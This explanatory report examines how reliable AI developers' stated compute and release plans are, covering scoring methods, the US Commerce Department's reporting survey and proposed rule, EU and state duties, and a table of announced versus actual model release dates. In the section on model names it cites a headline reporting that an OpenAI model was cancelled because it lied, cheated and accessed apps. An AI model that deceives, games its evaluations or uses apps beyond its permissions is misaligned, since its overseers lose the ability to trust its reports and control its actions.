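# Reliability of surveys of AI developers about compute and release plans

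## What a survey of developers' plans measures and how to score it

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models. Long before outsiders see a new model, its developer books chips and electricity and picks a date for the training run, the weeks or months in which the chips turn data into a model. A run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the chips perform. Because of this lead time, developers know things about next year that outsiders can only guess at, and governments and forecasters try to learn them by asking. A plan survey asks people what they themselves intend to do by a given date. An answer that contains a date or an amount is a stated plan, and so is a date or an amount that a developer gives to an investor, a supplier, a regulator or the public.

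Several governments now ask developers about their plans. The US Commerce Department has surveyed developers under the Defense Production Act, under which AI companies also had to start reporting their safety tests, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must include its compute estimate and method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission expects early notice because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Other rules give a forecaster much less information.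 New York's new law, as described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), requires large developers to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but not to disclose the size or date of a run that has not started.

Without developers' stated plans, a forecaster must extend past trends, which won't show in advance that a company is about to double its chip order or cancel a training run. A regulator can use the answers to hire and schedule the people who will test the model. Both need to know what kind of answer they are getting.

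### Intention, expectation, commitment, forecast

Suppose the head of training at an invented company says in January that she means to finish a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of June. That is an intention, which is what the person who will act has decided to try. If asked what she thinks will happen, she may give an expectation of September and closer to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the last chips usually arrive late. Her company has also made a commitment, a promise it would lose something by breaking, by signing a contract to pay for the chips from April whether or not it trains anything. An analyst who has heard all of this makes a forecast, putting the chance that the run ends by September at 55%. Anyone can make a forecast, including the head of training.

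A developer can honestly plan to finish in June and expect to finish in September. If one survey asks when she plans to finish and the next asks when she expects to, a careless scorer will record a delay when only the wording has changed. The European rule depends on what a company can reasonably foresee, so answers to it are expectations. Commitments also vary in strength. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Breaking it damages a company's reputation somewhat, while breaking a chip contract loses the company money.

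Market researchers have faced the same problem for decades when asking shoppers what they will buy. Guidance from Southern Illinois University defines purchase intention as the degree to which a consumer has a clear plan to buy a particular product, and says the question must specify the product and the period precisely if the answer is to predict anything. Answers to a vague question about a hypothetical product at an unstated time are closer to a general willingness to buy. "Do you plan to train larger models?" is vague in the same way.

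### Three scores for a set of plans

Once the planned dates have passed, a scorer can compare each plan with what happened. The conversion rate is the share of stated plans that the developers carried out at all. The realisation ratio is the actual amount divided by the planned amount. Slip is the actual date minus the stated date, so a positive slip means a late run. Here are four invented plans, with compute in units of 10^26 FLOP.

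| Plan | Planned compute | Planned finish | Actual compute | Actual finish | Realisation ratio | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | March 2025 | 0.8 | May 2025 | 0.8 | 2 months |
| B | 2.0 | June 2025 | 2.4 | June 2025 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 4.0 | September 2025 | 2.0 | January 2026 | 0.5 | 4 months |
| D | 3.0 | December 2025 | cancelled in November | none | 0 | none |

Three of the four runs went ahead, so the conversion rate is 75%. Those three finished an average of two months late. A cancelled run has no finishing date and is left out of the average, so a developer that cancels its most troubled projects will look punctual.

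There are several reasonable ways to average the realisation ratio. The three finished runs average 0.83, and counting the cancelled run as zero lowers the average to 0.63. Dividing total delivered compute by total planned compute (5.2 by 10.0) gives only 0.52, because the largest plan fell well short and the second largest was cancelled. The 0.52 figure is the right one for estimating total demand for chips, while 0.83 is better for predicting the size of a run that is already known to be going ahead. A published ratio is of little use without an explanation of how it was calculated.

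Measurement error limits how precisely these plans can be scored. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the European guidelines accept any method of estimating training compute that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If company A reports 0.8 under that rule, the true figure may be between 0.56 and 1.04, so the company may have fully met its plan. Only company C's shortfall is too large for this error to explain.

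### Bias and noise

If a company always finishes two months late, a forecaster can add two months to its planned dates. An error like this, with the same direction and roughly the same size each time, is a bias, and a forecaster with a record of past plans can remove it. Noise is the scatter that remains after the bias is removed, and no correction can remove it from a single plan.

The invented runs contain both. Multiplying each plan by 0.83, the average for the finished runs, predicts 0.83 for A, which is close to the real 0.8. For B it predicts 1.67 against an actual 2.4, and for C 3.33 against 2.0. The average is now right and two of the three predictions are still poor, even though the correction came from these very runs; on new plans it would probably do worse. (The formulas for a proper correction are a separate matter.)

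Adding up many independent plans reduces noise, because some turn out too high and others too low. This helps a statistical office that surveys thousands of firms. It helps much less with frontier AI, where a handful of companies train the largest models and may all be waiting for the same chips, which would push their errors in the same direction.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

The simplest check on a survey is to ask the same people the same question a little later and see whether their answers match. Psychologists call the degree of agreement test-retest reliability. Predictive validity, a separate property, is how well the answers predict the outcome. *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, a marketing science paper, treats random measurement error and systematic bias as separate threats to prediction. It estimates random error from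 a small study in which people rated new product concepts twice, and assesses predictive validity using separate data on what people later bought. Researchers have often skipped even the test-retest check. Peter (1979) cited a finding that only one of some 300 works on brand loyalty gave a test-retest figure.

Survey answers can be reliable without being accurate. *An Investigation of Psychometric Properties of Market Research Measures* found purchase-intention scales reliable on retest, and also examined respondents' habits of agreeing with whatever the question proposes and giving the answer that sounds good. Both habits are likely to recur when the question is repeated. The problem is worse for an AI company, because a spokesperson who gives the official release date today will give the same official date next week. The two answers will agree perfectly, but their agreement won't show whether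 the company can meet that date.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI tools had made their work. Median answers to its three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The versions correlated moderately, and METR excluded only 3% of respondents for anomalous answers. It still cautioned that the results were "not necessarily grounded in reality", because it had run an experiment that checked such beliefs against measured times.

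### Wrong about the level, useful about the order

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They studied 16 individual programmers with an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 completed tasks took two hours on average.

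The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After finishing, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Yet the forecasts were informative about which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. Doubling every forecast, or adding an hour to each, does not change the correlation, so it can be fairly high even when the forecasts are far too high or too low. The programmers also had some idea of where AI would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks with the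 largest forecast savings.

These results come from the tools of February to June 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and believes the true gain is probably larger, for a reason discussed below. The ordering seems to hold in the newer data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's re-analysis, put the saving at 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large one, against 6% over the whole sample. This is one estimate from data that METR itself distrusts, so it deserves modest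 weight.

The figure of 0.6 is not a good guide to training runs. The programmers were forecasting a couple of hours of their own work. A company's run depends on chip suppliers and power connections, and the company, unlike the programmers, may gain from sounding ambitious to investors. Runs can also be cancelled, and a correlation between forecast and actual time can only include finished tasks. In the invented set above, planned and actual compute correlate at 0.58 across the three finished runs. Counting the cancelled run as zero lowers the correlation to 0.14.

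The method does carry over. A scorer should check the level of compute and the order of developers separately, because a survey that gets the level wrong may still show which developer will train the largest model.

### Plans that are still open, and plans nobody saw

Otherwise careful comparisons go wrong because scoring starts before every plan has run its course. Suppose the four plans are scored at the end of December 2025, when Run C is three months overdue and still going. The conversion rate is 50% if Run C counts as a failure, 67% if it is left out, and 75% if the scorer waits until January. Leaving it out also halves the average slip, from two months to one, because the runs still open are disproportionately the late ones. Statisticians call such a case censored. The scorer knows that the slip is at least three months and should record it that way.

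A plan whose date is still in the future has been neither kept nor broken, so it should not be included in an average yet. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that under the White House accord the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Anyone who checked those promises in early December 2026 and found few of them complete would have learned almost nothing about reliability. METR's survey also contains a forecast that can't be scored yet: the median respondent expects AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 a year earlier. METR hopes to ask the same people again, but that would compare a forecast with another self-report, which is a weaker test than checking whether a deadline was met.

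Filling gaps with averages is sometimes reasonable. A few tasks in the first METR trial never finished review, so Becker and colleagues gave them the mean review time for similar tasks and found that other methods gave similar results. The programmers had already done the work on those tasks and only part of the time was missing, but a scorer who fills in a value for an unfinished training run is guessing whether the run will be completed.

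Plans that never became public are harder to handle because the scorer cannot count them. METR's second experiment had a similar problem. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI, so the tasks on which AI would have helped most were the most likely to be missing. Because METR could ask about the missing tasks, it could work out the direction of the bias, and it thinks its estimate of how much AI helped is too low. With AI companies, even the direction is unclear. A company's conversion rate will overstate the reliability of its plans as a whole if it announces only the runs it feels sure of, and understate their reliability if it announces its boldest projects to attract capital.

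Plans that become known only after the outcome are the worst evidence. When a company launches a model and says it had been working towards that month for a year, we learn of the plan because it succeeded, while failed plans have no launch to prompt a mention. The METR trial avoided this problem by having programmers write down every forecast before the coin flip. Someone scoring AI developers can do the same by including only plans with a dated record from before the outcome, and by keeping each plan on the list until its developer delivers or gives up.

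## The US Commerce Department's survey of AI developers

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to check that American industry can support the country's defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls and has long surveyed defence-related industries, took on the job. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models, as it reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced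 Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said at a Stanford event that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety data, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. That could mean reporting runs only after they had started. But the U.S. Department of Commerce later said that companies had told it about their plans to train powerful models, their large computing clusters, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The government did not release a count of the plans it collected.

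Some of the survey's questions can be guessed from a letter by SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies. SIIA asked the Bureau to revise the benchmarks companies used to report their models' performance, and to focus less on "the concept of a 'pause' in development or deployment". It also noted that some large developers agreed on common principles for counting training compute only after the survey went out. Two companies planning identical runs could therefore have given different figures in early 2024.

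### The rule proposed in September 2024

The Bureau called this first survey a pilot in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and proposed to replace it with a permanent quarterly system. The new system would have covered any company that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or that acquired or developed a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) points out, so the proposal would have covered fewer clusters.

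A cluster at the second threshold, running at maximum speed, would reach the first threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At a third of that speed, it would need five weeks. A company that already owned such a cluster could therefore decide on, start and finish a reportable run within one quarter.

Companies had to email notifications by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, identifying the reportable activities they planned in the six months after each date. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report still had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. If it notified in April 2025 and had nothing more to report, its last confirmation would be due in January 2027.

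The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It thought that all or virtually all models then in use had needed less compute than the compute threshold.

### Checking each plan against the next notification

Each window covers six months and a new one opens every three months, so every date falls inside two windows. The Bureau would have seen most plans twice before the planned date, once three to six months ahead and once within three months. The examples below show what it would have seen for three invented runs, all planned to start on 1 September.

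| Notification | Run P, on time | Run Q, three months late | Run R, cancelled in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | planned for September | planned for September | planned for September |
| 15 July | planned for September | planned for September | planned for September |
| 15 October | started | planned for December | absent |
| 15 January | already notified | started | absent |

By January the Bureau could have calculated a conversion rate of two in three and an average delay of six weeks for the runs that started. With a few years of data, it could also have checked whether plans made five months ahead are much less accurate than plans made six weeks ahead, which would help forecasters. Confirmations of no activity also reveal errors in the other direction, such as when a company confirms in July that it plans nothing and then starts a run in September. Lists of announced plans never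 show these errors.

Gaps in the draft regulation would have undermined some of this. It did not require notifications to include a start date or an amount of compute, so the Bureau would have had to ask for both in its follow-up questions. Without the amounts, it could not calculate a realisation ratio, only whether a run had passed 10^26. Run R's disappearance from the list could mean that its developer had cancelled it or moved it beyond the new window. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau expected companies to report changes since their last filing, which ought to include cancellations, but the draft regulation has no separate line for them.

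The survey would also have covered few runs. If ten companies each reported two planned runs a year and carried out 16 of the 20, the conversion rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%, even if the companies' decisions were independent. It would have taken several years to tell a fairly reliable group of developers from a very reliable one.

Much of the public comment was about the reporting schedule, which affects how well companies' plans can be checked against outcomes. SIIA wanted notifications every six months or every year. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from another technology trade body, asked for the same, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. With a filing every six months and a six-month window, the Bureau would see each plan once and then its outcome, and would miss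 any revision in between. With one filing a year, it would get no advance notice of activities in half of each year unless it also lengthened the window. CCIA also proposed that a company with no new developments should be able to confirm that an activity continues instead of describing it again. This would save a lot of work and seems harmless for a data centre in steady use, but for a training run it could hide a change in the finishing date.

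The industry groups based their case on the cost of reporting. The Bureau had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and all three groups called this too low. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours regulation, supported the quarterly schedule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and considered the cost minimal compared with that of building a large model. The Center is probably right about the cost, but it is harder to judge whether more frequent reporting would have produced better answers.

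### What an honest company could not know

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the rule but doubted that companies could fully comply. In its comment, MIRI (2024) argued that progress is too fast for developers to know everything they will do in the next six months. Large training runs take months, but a new algorithm or a better way to improve a finished model can change plans within weeks.

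The compute threshold adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a company plans a main run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. The second stage may take from 0.05 to 0.3 × 10^26 operations, depending on how good the model is after the first, so nobody at the company can say in April whether the total will cross the threshold. The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but didn't say whether to add together successive runs on one model. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

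Companies that rent out computers know even less. The Chamber noted that their answers would have to draw on the business teams that forecast customers' need for compute. Whether such a company builds a reportable cluster next spring may depend on a customer who has not yet signed a contract. Its answer is a forecast of other people's behaviour, so a wrong answer should not be scored as a failure to do what the company intended.

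MIRI proposed two remedies. A company that unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold should tell the Bureau promptly, for example within one business week. The Bureau should also adjust the interval between filings to the typical length of large runs, partly by monitoring how accurately developers predicted their own activity over the next six months. The second proposal amounts to the scoring exercise described above, and the Bureau's draft contained nothing like it.

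### "Plans" without a definition

The draft defined "AI model", "company", "training run" and nine other terms, but not "plans". A company had to file if it "plans, within six months, to engage in" a reportable activity. Elsewhere the Bureau wrote of "having the intent to develop" a model and of activities "planned to occur". The law blog Inside Government Contracts (2024) read this to mean that intent alone triggers the duty, which is surely correct but gives a respondent little help in deciding what counts as a plan.

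A company may have scheduled a training run for early July while its engineers expect the chips to be ready only in August. A reporting window from 15 January to 15 July would include the scheduled date but not the expected one. One careful lawyer would report the run and another would leave it out, and both could defend the decision. The same goes for a run that a research team has proposed but the board has not funded, or one that will go ahead only if a smaller test succeeds. If companies settle these cases differently, differences in their conversion rates will partly reflect how their lawyers interpreted the question.

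The Bureau defined "knowledge" by reference to its export regulations, where the word covers awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but the reporting duty never uses the word. If the Bureau had required companies to report any run that they knew, in this sense, would start within six months, respondents would have had a standard to apply. Their answers would also have been expectations, which are easier to score than intentions. The Center for AI Policy asked more generally for a clearer description of the information required.

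### Reasons to report too much or too little

A company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown. The fine is trivial beside the cost of a run above the threshold, but the prospect of prison probably makes whoever signs the form more careful. The penalty would have applied to failing to report a plan, but not to reporting one that was never carried out. A cautious company would therefore have reason to list every run it might start. The share of listed runs it carried out would then be low, even if its managers knew which ones they really intended to start.

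Companies that had never filed had the opposite incentive, to under-report. An article on Mondaq warned that a single notification would lead to a questionnaire and then seven quarters of confirmations. A smaller developer with a half-formed plan for a run just above 10^26 therefore had good reason to decide that it was not yet a plan, or to shrink the run slightly. Large developers could have over-reported while newcomers under-reported, in which case applying a single correction to all the answers would have made one group's less accurate.

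Developers could also avoid a reporting threshold by splitting up their compute use. MIRI wanted cloud companies to report on customers who used less compute than the threshold, because these customers might be trying to get around the rule. It also worried that developers might start a risky run just after filing. Under the draft's schedule, a company that decided on 16 April to start a run the following week would not have had to report it until 15 July.

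Secrecy probably makes the answers more accurate, because a company gains nothing with investors by exaggerating to the Bureau in private. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of the answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. But companies also have to believe that their answers will stay secret. The Bureau proposed to collect notifications by email. SIIA objected that sending an encrypted attachment and then its password to the same inbox protects little if someone breaks into the inbox, and CCIA and the Chamber asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The law firm Hinckley Allen cited recent hacking campaigns that it linked to China. A company with such worries can technically comply with the rule and still give answers too general to be scored for accuracy.

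Under the proposal, each company would have reported both its plans and their outcomes. If a company did a training run half the size it had planned and said this had been the plan all along, the Bureau would have had little evidence to check this claim. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, suggested a registry of large collections of advanced chips, which the government could use to check companies' reports, and a confidential channel for employees, partly in case a company's filing was intentionally misleading. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, also proposed a voluntary way for staff and outsiders to report, and extra reports between the quarterly dates. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth organisation Encode Justice, asked that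 the Bureau be able to request information in the two weeks before or after a large run begins and in the two weeks before a model's release. These last requests would be more useful than another quarterly form for comparing plans with outcomes, because they would record the actual dates at about the time the events happened.

### What happened after January 2025

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Hinckley Allen counted only 50 comments and expected a final rule within months. The government's power to make one was already in dispute. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker from South Carolina called this use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach" and probably illegal, and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states.

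The Bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a text collected in November 2024. Because the rule was only proposed, companies never had to begin the quarterly notifications. Besides Biden's order, the Bureau had cited the Defense Production Act and an older order delegating powers under it, so a later administration could probably try again without a new law, though it would face the same legal objection.

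That left the survey of January 2024 as the only round. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of its answers with what the companies went on to train, and outsiders can't make one because the answers are confidential. Officials with access could try, using outside estimates of what the companies later trained, but they would have only one set of answers from a handful of companies, given before developers had agreed on how to count compute. The quarterly system, which never started, would have produced much better evidence.

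### Duties in force in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a compulsory survey of developers' plans, through the two-week notification duty described earlier. The duty has applied since August 2025, and its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. A company following them would report a figure for a run that had not yet started, so the figure would be a stated plan in the sense used here.

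The EU AI Act's notification has some advantages over the American draft as a source of data on reliability. It includes an estimate of compute, and because it reports an expectation, nobody has to decide what counts as a plan. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including the compute and time actually used in training, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission could therefore divide the actual compute by the estimate to get a realisation ratio for each model. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is a more serious threat to a large company than $10,000.

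But the Act has no regular filing dates. A developer notifies the Commission about each model when it foresees that the model will cross the threshold, and it does not have to submit a revised schedule every quarter. A developer with no model near the threshold files nothing, so there is no equivalent of the confirmation of no activity. The notice may also come late. The Act's preamble notes only that developers can know before training is complete that they will cross the threshold, and a notice sent a week before a run ends is of little use to a forecaster. Notices are also less informative than when the Act was written, because the largest runs now far exceed 10^25 and forecasters already expect a leading developer's next model to cross the threshold. The amount of compute would be new information, but the Commission does not have to publish it.

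American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition includes a developer who has begun training a model and "intends to use" that much compute, but the developer does not have to report that intention. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish information about a new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, by default every three months. These summaries cover unreleased models but don't have to mention the next training run.

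New York's law, which as noted earlier does not ask about future runs either, takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

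## Announced and actual release dates of AI models

Outsiders can check release dates more easily than any other stated plan, because launches are public. Companies' answers to the Bureau are confidential, and nobody outside a company can watch a training run begin. Executives also name release dates freely in interviews, in posts on X and sometimes in developer documentation. The table below covers ten models from 2024 to late 2026 for which somebody named a release date or window.

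Slip is the time from the last day of the first release window given to the actual release. If an executive said "by the end of the year", the count starts on 31 December. A release anywhere inside the window has a slip of zero, so this rule favors developers. "Press report" marks a date that journalists attributed to a company's internal plans.

| Model | First date or window | Who gave it | What happened | Slip |
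|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | by mid-2024 | press report | released 7 August 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | by end of 2024 | Anthropic | never released | none |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | by end of 2024 | Elon Musk, July 2024 | released 17 February 2025 | 48 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | press report | previewed 5 April 2025, not released | none |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | by end of 2025 | Musk, August 2025 | unreleased on 10 November 2026 | over 10 months so far |
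| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | late May 2026 | Musk, April 2026 | out by 12 August 2026 | 0 to 73 days |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | xAI | released 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | about 12 September 2026 | Musk, 2 September 2026 | still needed fixes on 14 September | unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | press report | cancelled in September 2026 | none |
| Grok 4.8 (xAI) | limited rollout by mid-November 2026 | Musk, about 10 November 2026 | reported to be in beta on 29 November | not scored |

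Six of the ten come from xAI, which Musk founded and SpaceX bought in February 2026. Musk's date for Grok 3 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Opus appear in *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025), a news article from the first days of January. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that uses a calendar of launches, gives 17 February 2025 as Grok 3's release date. The dates for GPT-5 and Behemoth come from The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*.

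Some of the evidence about the smaller Grok models is thin. The plan for Grok 4.5 comes from a post on BestHub, a site for software developers. The ten-day promise for Grok 4.7 comes from Basenor's *Grok's Roadmap* (2026), a shop's blog that quotes Musk's post. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports only that Musk was still talking on 14 September about repairing Grok 4.7's handling of images and other media, which doesn't settle whether the model was late.

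### How late, and how many never came

The delay is known exactly or within limits for five models. Grok 4.6 was on time, Grok 3 was 48 days late, Grok 4.5 was between 0 and 73 days late, and GPT-5 was 13 months late. Grok 5 is more than ten months late and has not been released. The median delay is therefore between 48 and 73 days, or roughly two months. Grok 5's final delay won't change the median because it is already above it. The average delay is already at least five months and will keep rising until Grok 5 is released.

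The median also depends heavily on how a few models are scored. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 would come out later that year, and it did. Scoring GPT-5 from that statement instead of the earlier press report lowers the median to between 0 and 48 days. Treating the three models that never came out as infinitely late, as a customer waiting for them arguably would, raises the median to about a year or more.

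Three of the ten models never came out. Another three have no settled outcome, since Grok 5 and Grok 4.8 are still pending and the outcome for Grok 4.7 is unclear. The fairer figure is therefore three of the other seven, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 75%. Even this wide interval assumes that the seven are a random sample of all models with stated dates, which they are not.

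Journalists write more about AI models that miss their release dates than about those released on time. The January 2025 article on Grok 3, for example, opens by remarking that the list of late flagship models keeps growing, but such a list leaves out the models that arrived on schedule. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it also promised a coding model for August and a multimodal agent for September, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A fair sample should include routine promises like these as well as the date for Grok 5.

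Press reports of internal plans make the problem worse. Of the three such plans in the table, two were for models that never came out and one was for a model delayed by more than a year. Journalists often learn of an internal date from people who are unhappy that the company missed it, while plans met on schedule mostly stay unknown. Of the four models with a publicly announced date and a settled outcome, only Claude 3.5 Opus never came out.

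A researcher could get a better sample by starting from launches and looking for an earlier promised release date for each model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts eight models released between 9 and 18 November 2026 alone. This method would add models released on time but not cancelled ones, so the researcher would also have to go through everything each company's executives said in a fixed period.

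### What counts as a release

Two people can score the same launch differently because a model becomes available in stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on models whose files anyone can download, recommends recording four milestones: the announcement, access through the developer's own servers, publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and use by particular groups. Its example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced and made available online on 16 July 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, so a company that wanted to run the model on its own machines had to wait eleven days after the launch.

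According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025, the day it released two smaller Llama 4 models. Behemoth was on time if an announcement counts as a release, but the table lists it as unreleased because nobody outside Meta could use it.

Model names can also mislead scorers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI dropped it in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A forecaster who had predicted "GPT-6.1 Astra in October" was wrong, while one who had predicted "an improved Astra in October" was off by 17 days. The conversion rate is therefore zero under the first wording and 100% under the second.

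OpenAI also changed its plans for GPT-5. It released GPT-4.5 first and redesigned GPT-5 so that it broke with the traditional format of a large language model. The model it released in August 2025 was probably quite different from the one it had in mind for mid-2024. A developer that chooses which system gets the name can meet its date with a weaker model or miss it while waiting for a stronger one. This is one reason to ask developers about a planned model's compute as well as its name.

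### A date that kept moving

Grok 5 has had at least three target dates. Musk first said on 7 August 2025 that it would be out before the end of that year. At an investment conference that November, he aimed for the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, reported that by August 2026 the target was the end of 2026. On 10 November 2026, Musk said Grok 5 should overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

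| When Musk or xAI spoke | Target | Time left until the end of the window |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | end of 2025 | just under 5 months |
| November 2025 | first quarter of 2026 | about 4½ months |
| August 2026 | end of 2026 | about 5 months |
| November 2026 | 2 or 3 months | 3 months |

The expected remaining time was no shorter after a year of work. The November 2026 figure is lower, but it is a prediction about beating a rival's model, and Musk gave no launch date with it.

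The number of models planned before Grok 5 also grew. In August 2026 the plan was to release Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 first. By mid-September Musk was also describing a Grok 4.8 and a Grok 4.9, and saying that Grok 5 would be the one to reach artificial general intelligence. That goal is hard to meet, and whenever a model falls short of it, xAI can release the model under a smaller number and keep the name Grok 5 for later. This seems to be roughly what the company has done. The release date of the next numbered Grok model is therefore a much better-defined forecasting question than the release date of Grok 5.

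Dates given close to a launch were more reliable in the few cases available. On 13 February 2025 Musk said that Grok 3 would be out in a matter of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). It came out four days later. Altman's February 2025 window for GPT-5 was wide, but the model arrived nearly five months before it closed. This pattern is plausible because a company close to launch has usually finished the main training run and knows what the model can do.

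Musk's statements about Grok 3 also show how much wording matters. In July 2024 he posted, without qualification, that the model would come at the end of the year. In August he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it would "hopefully" be available in 2024 "if we're lucky", and he called leading performance an aspiration that xAI might not achieve. The post stated an intention, while the interview came closer to an expectation. News reports in January 2025 mostly judged him by the post.

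### Why models came late or not at all

Weak results are the best-documented cause of the delay to Meta's Behemoth model. Meta planned to launch it in April 2025 alongside its first developer conference, then moved the launch to June and later to "fall or later", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. Engineers had struggled to make it much better than earlier models, and some staff doubted it would live up to Meta's public claims of beating its rivals. Nusca (2025) adds in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta never publicly committed to a date and might have released the model sooner by limiting its capabilities.

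Anthropic seems to have withheld Claude 3.5 Opus for commercial reasons. It had said that the model would come out by the end of 2024 and later removed every mention of it from its documentation. According to one report, Anthropic finished training the model but concluded that releasing it did not make economic sense. If that is right, Anthropic fulfilled its plan to train the model but not its plan to release it, and accurate surveys of the two kinds of plan would have recorded different outcomes.

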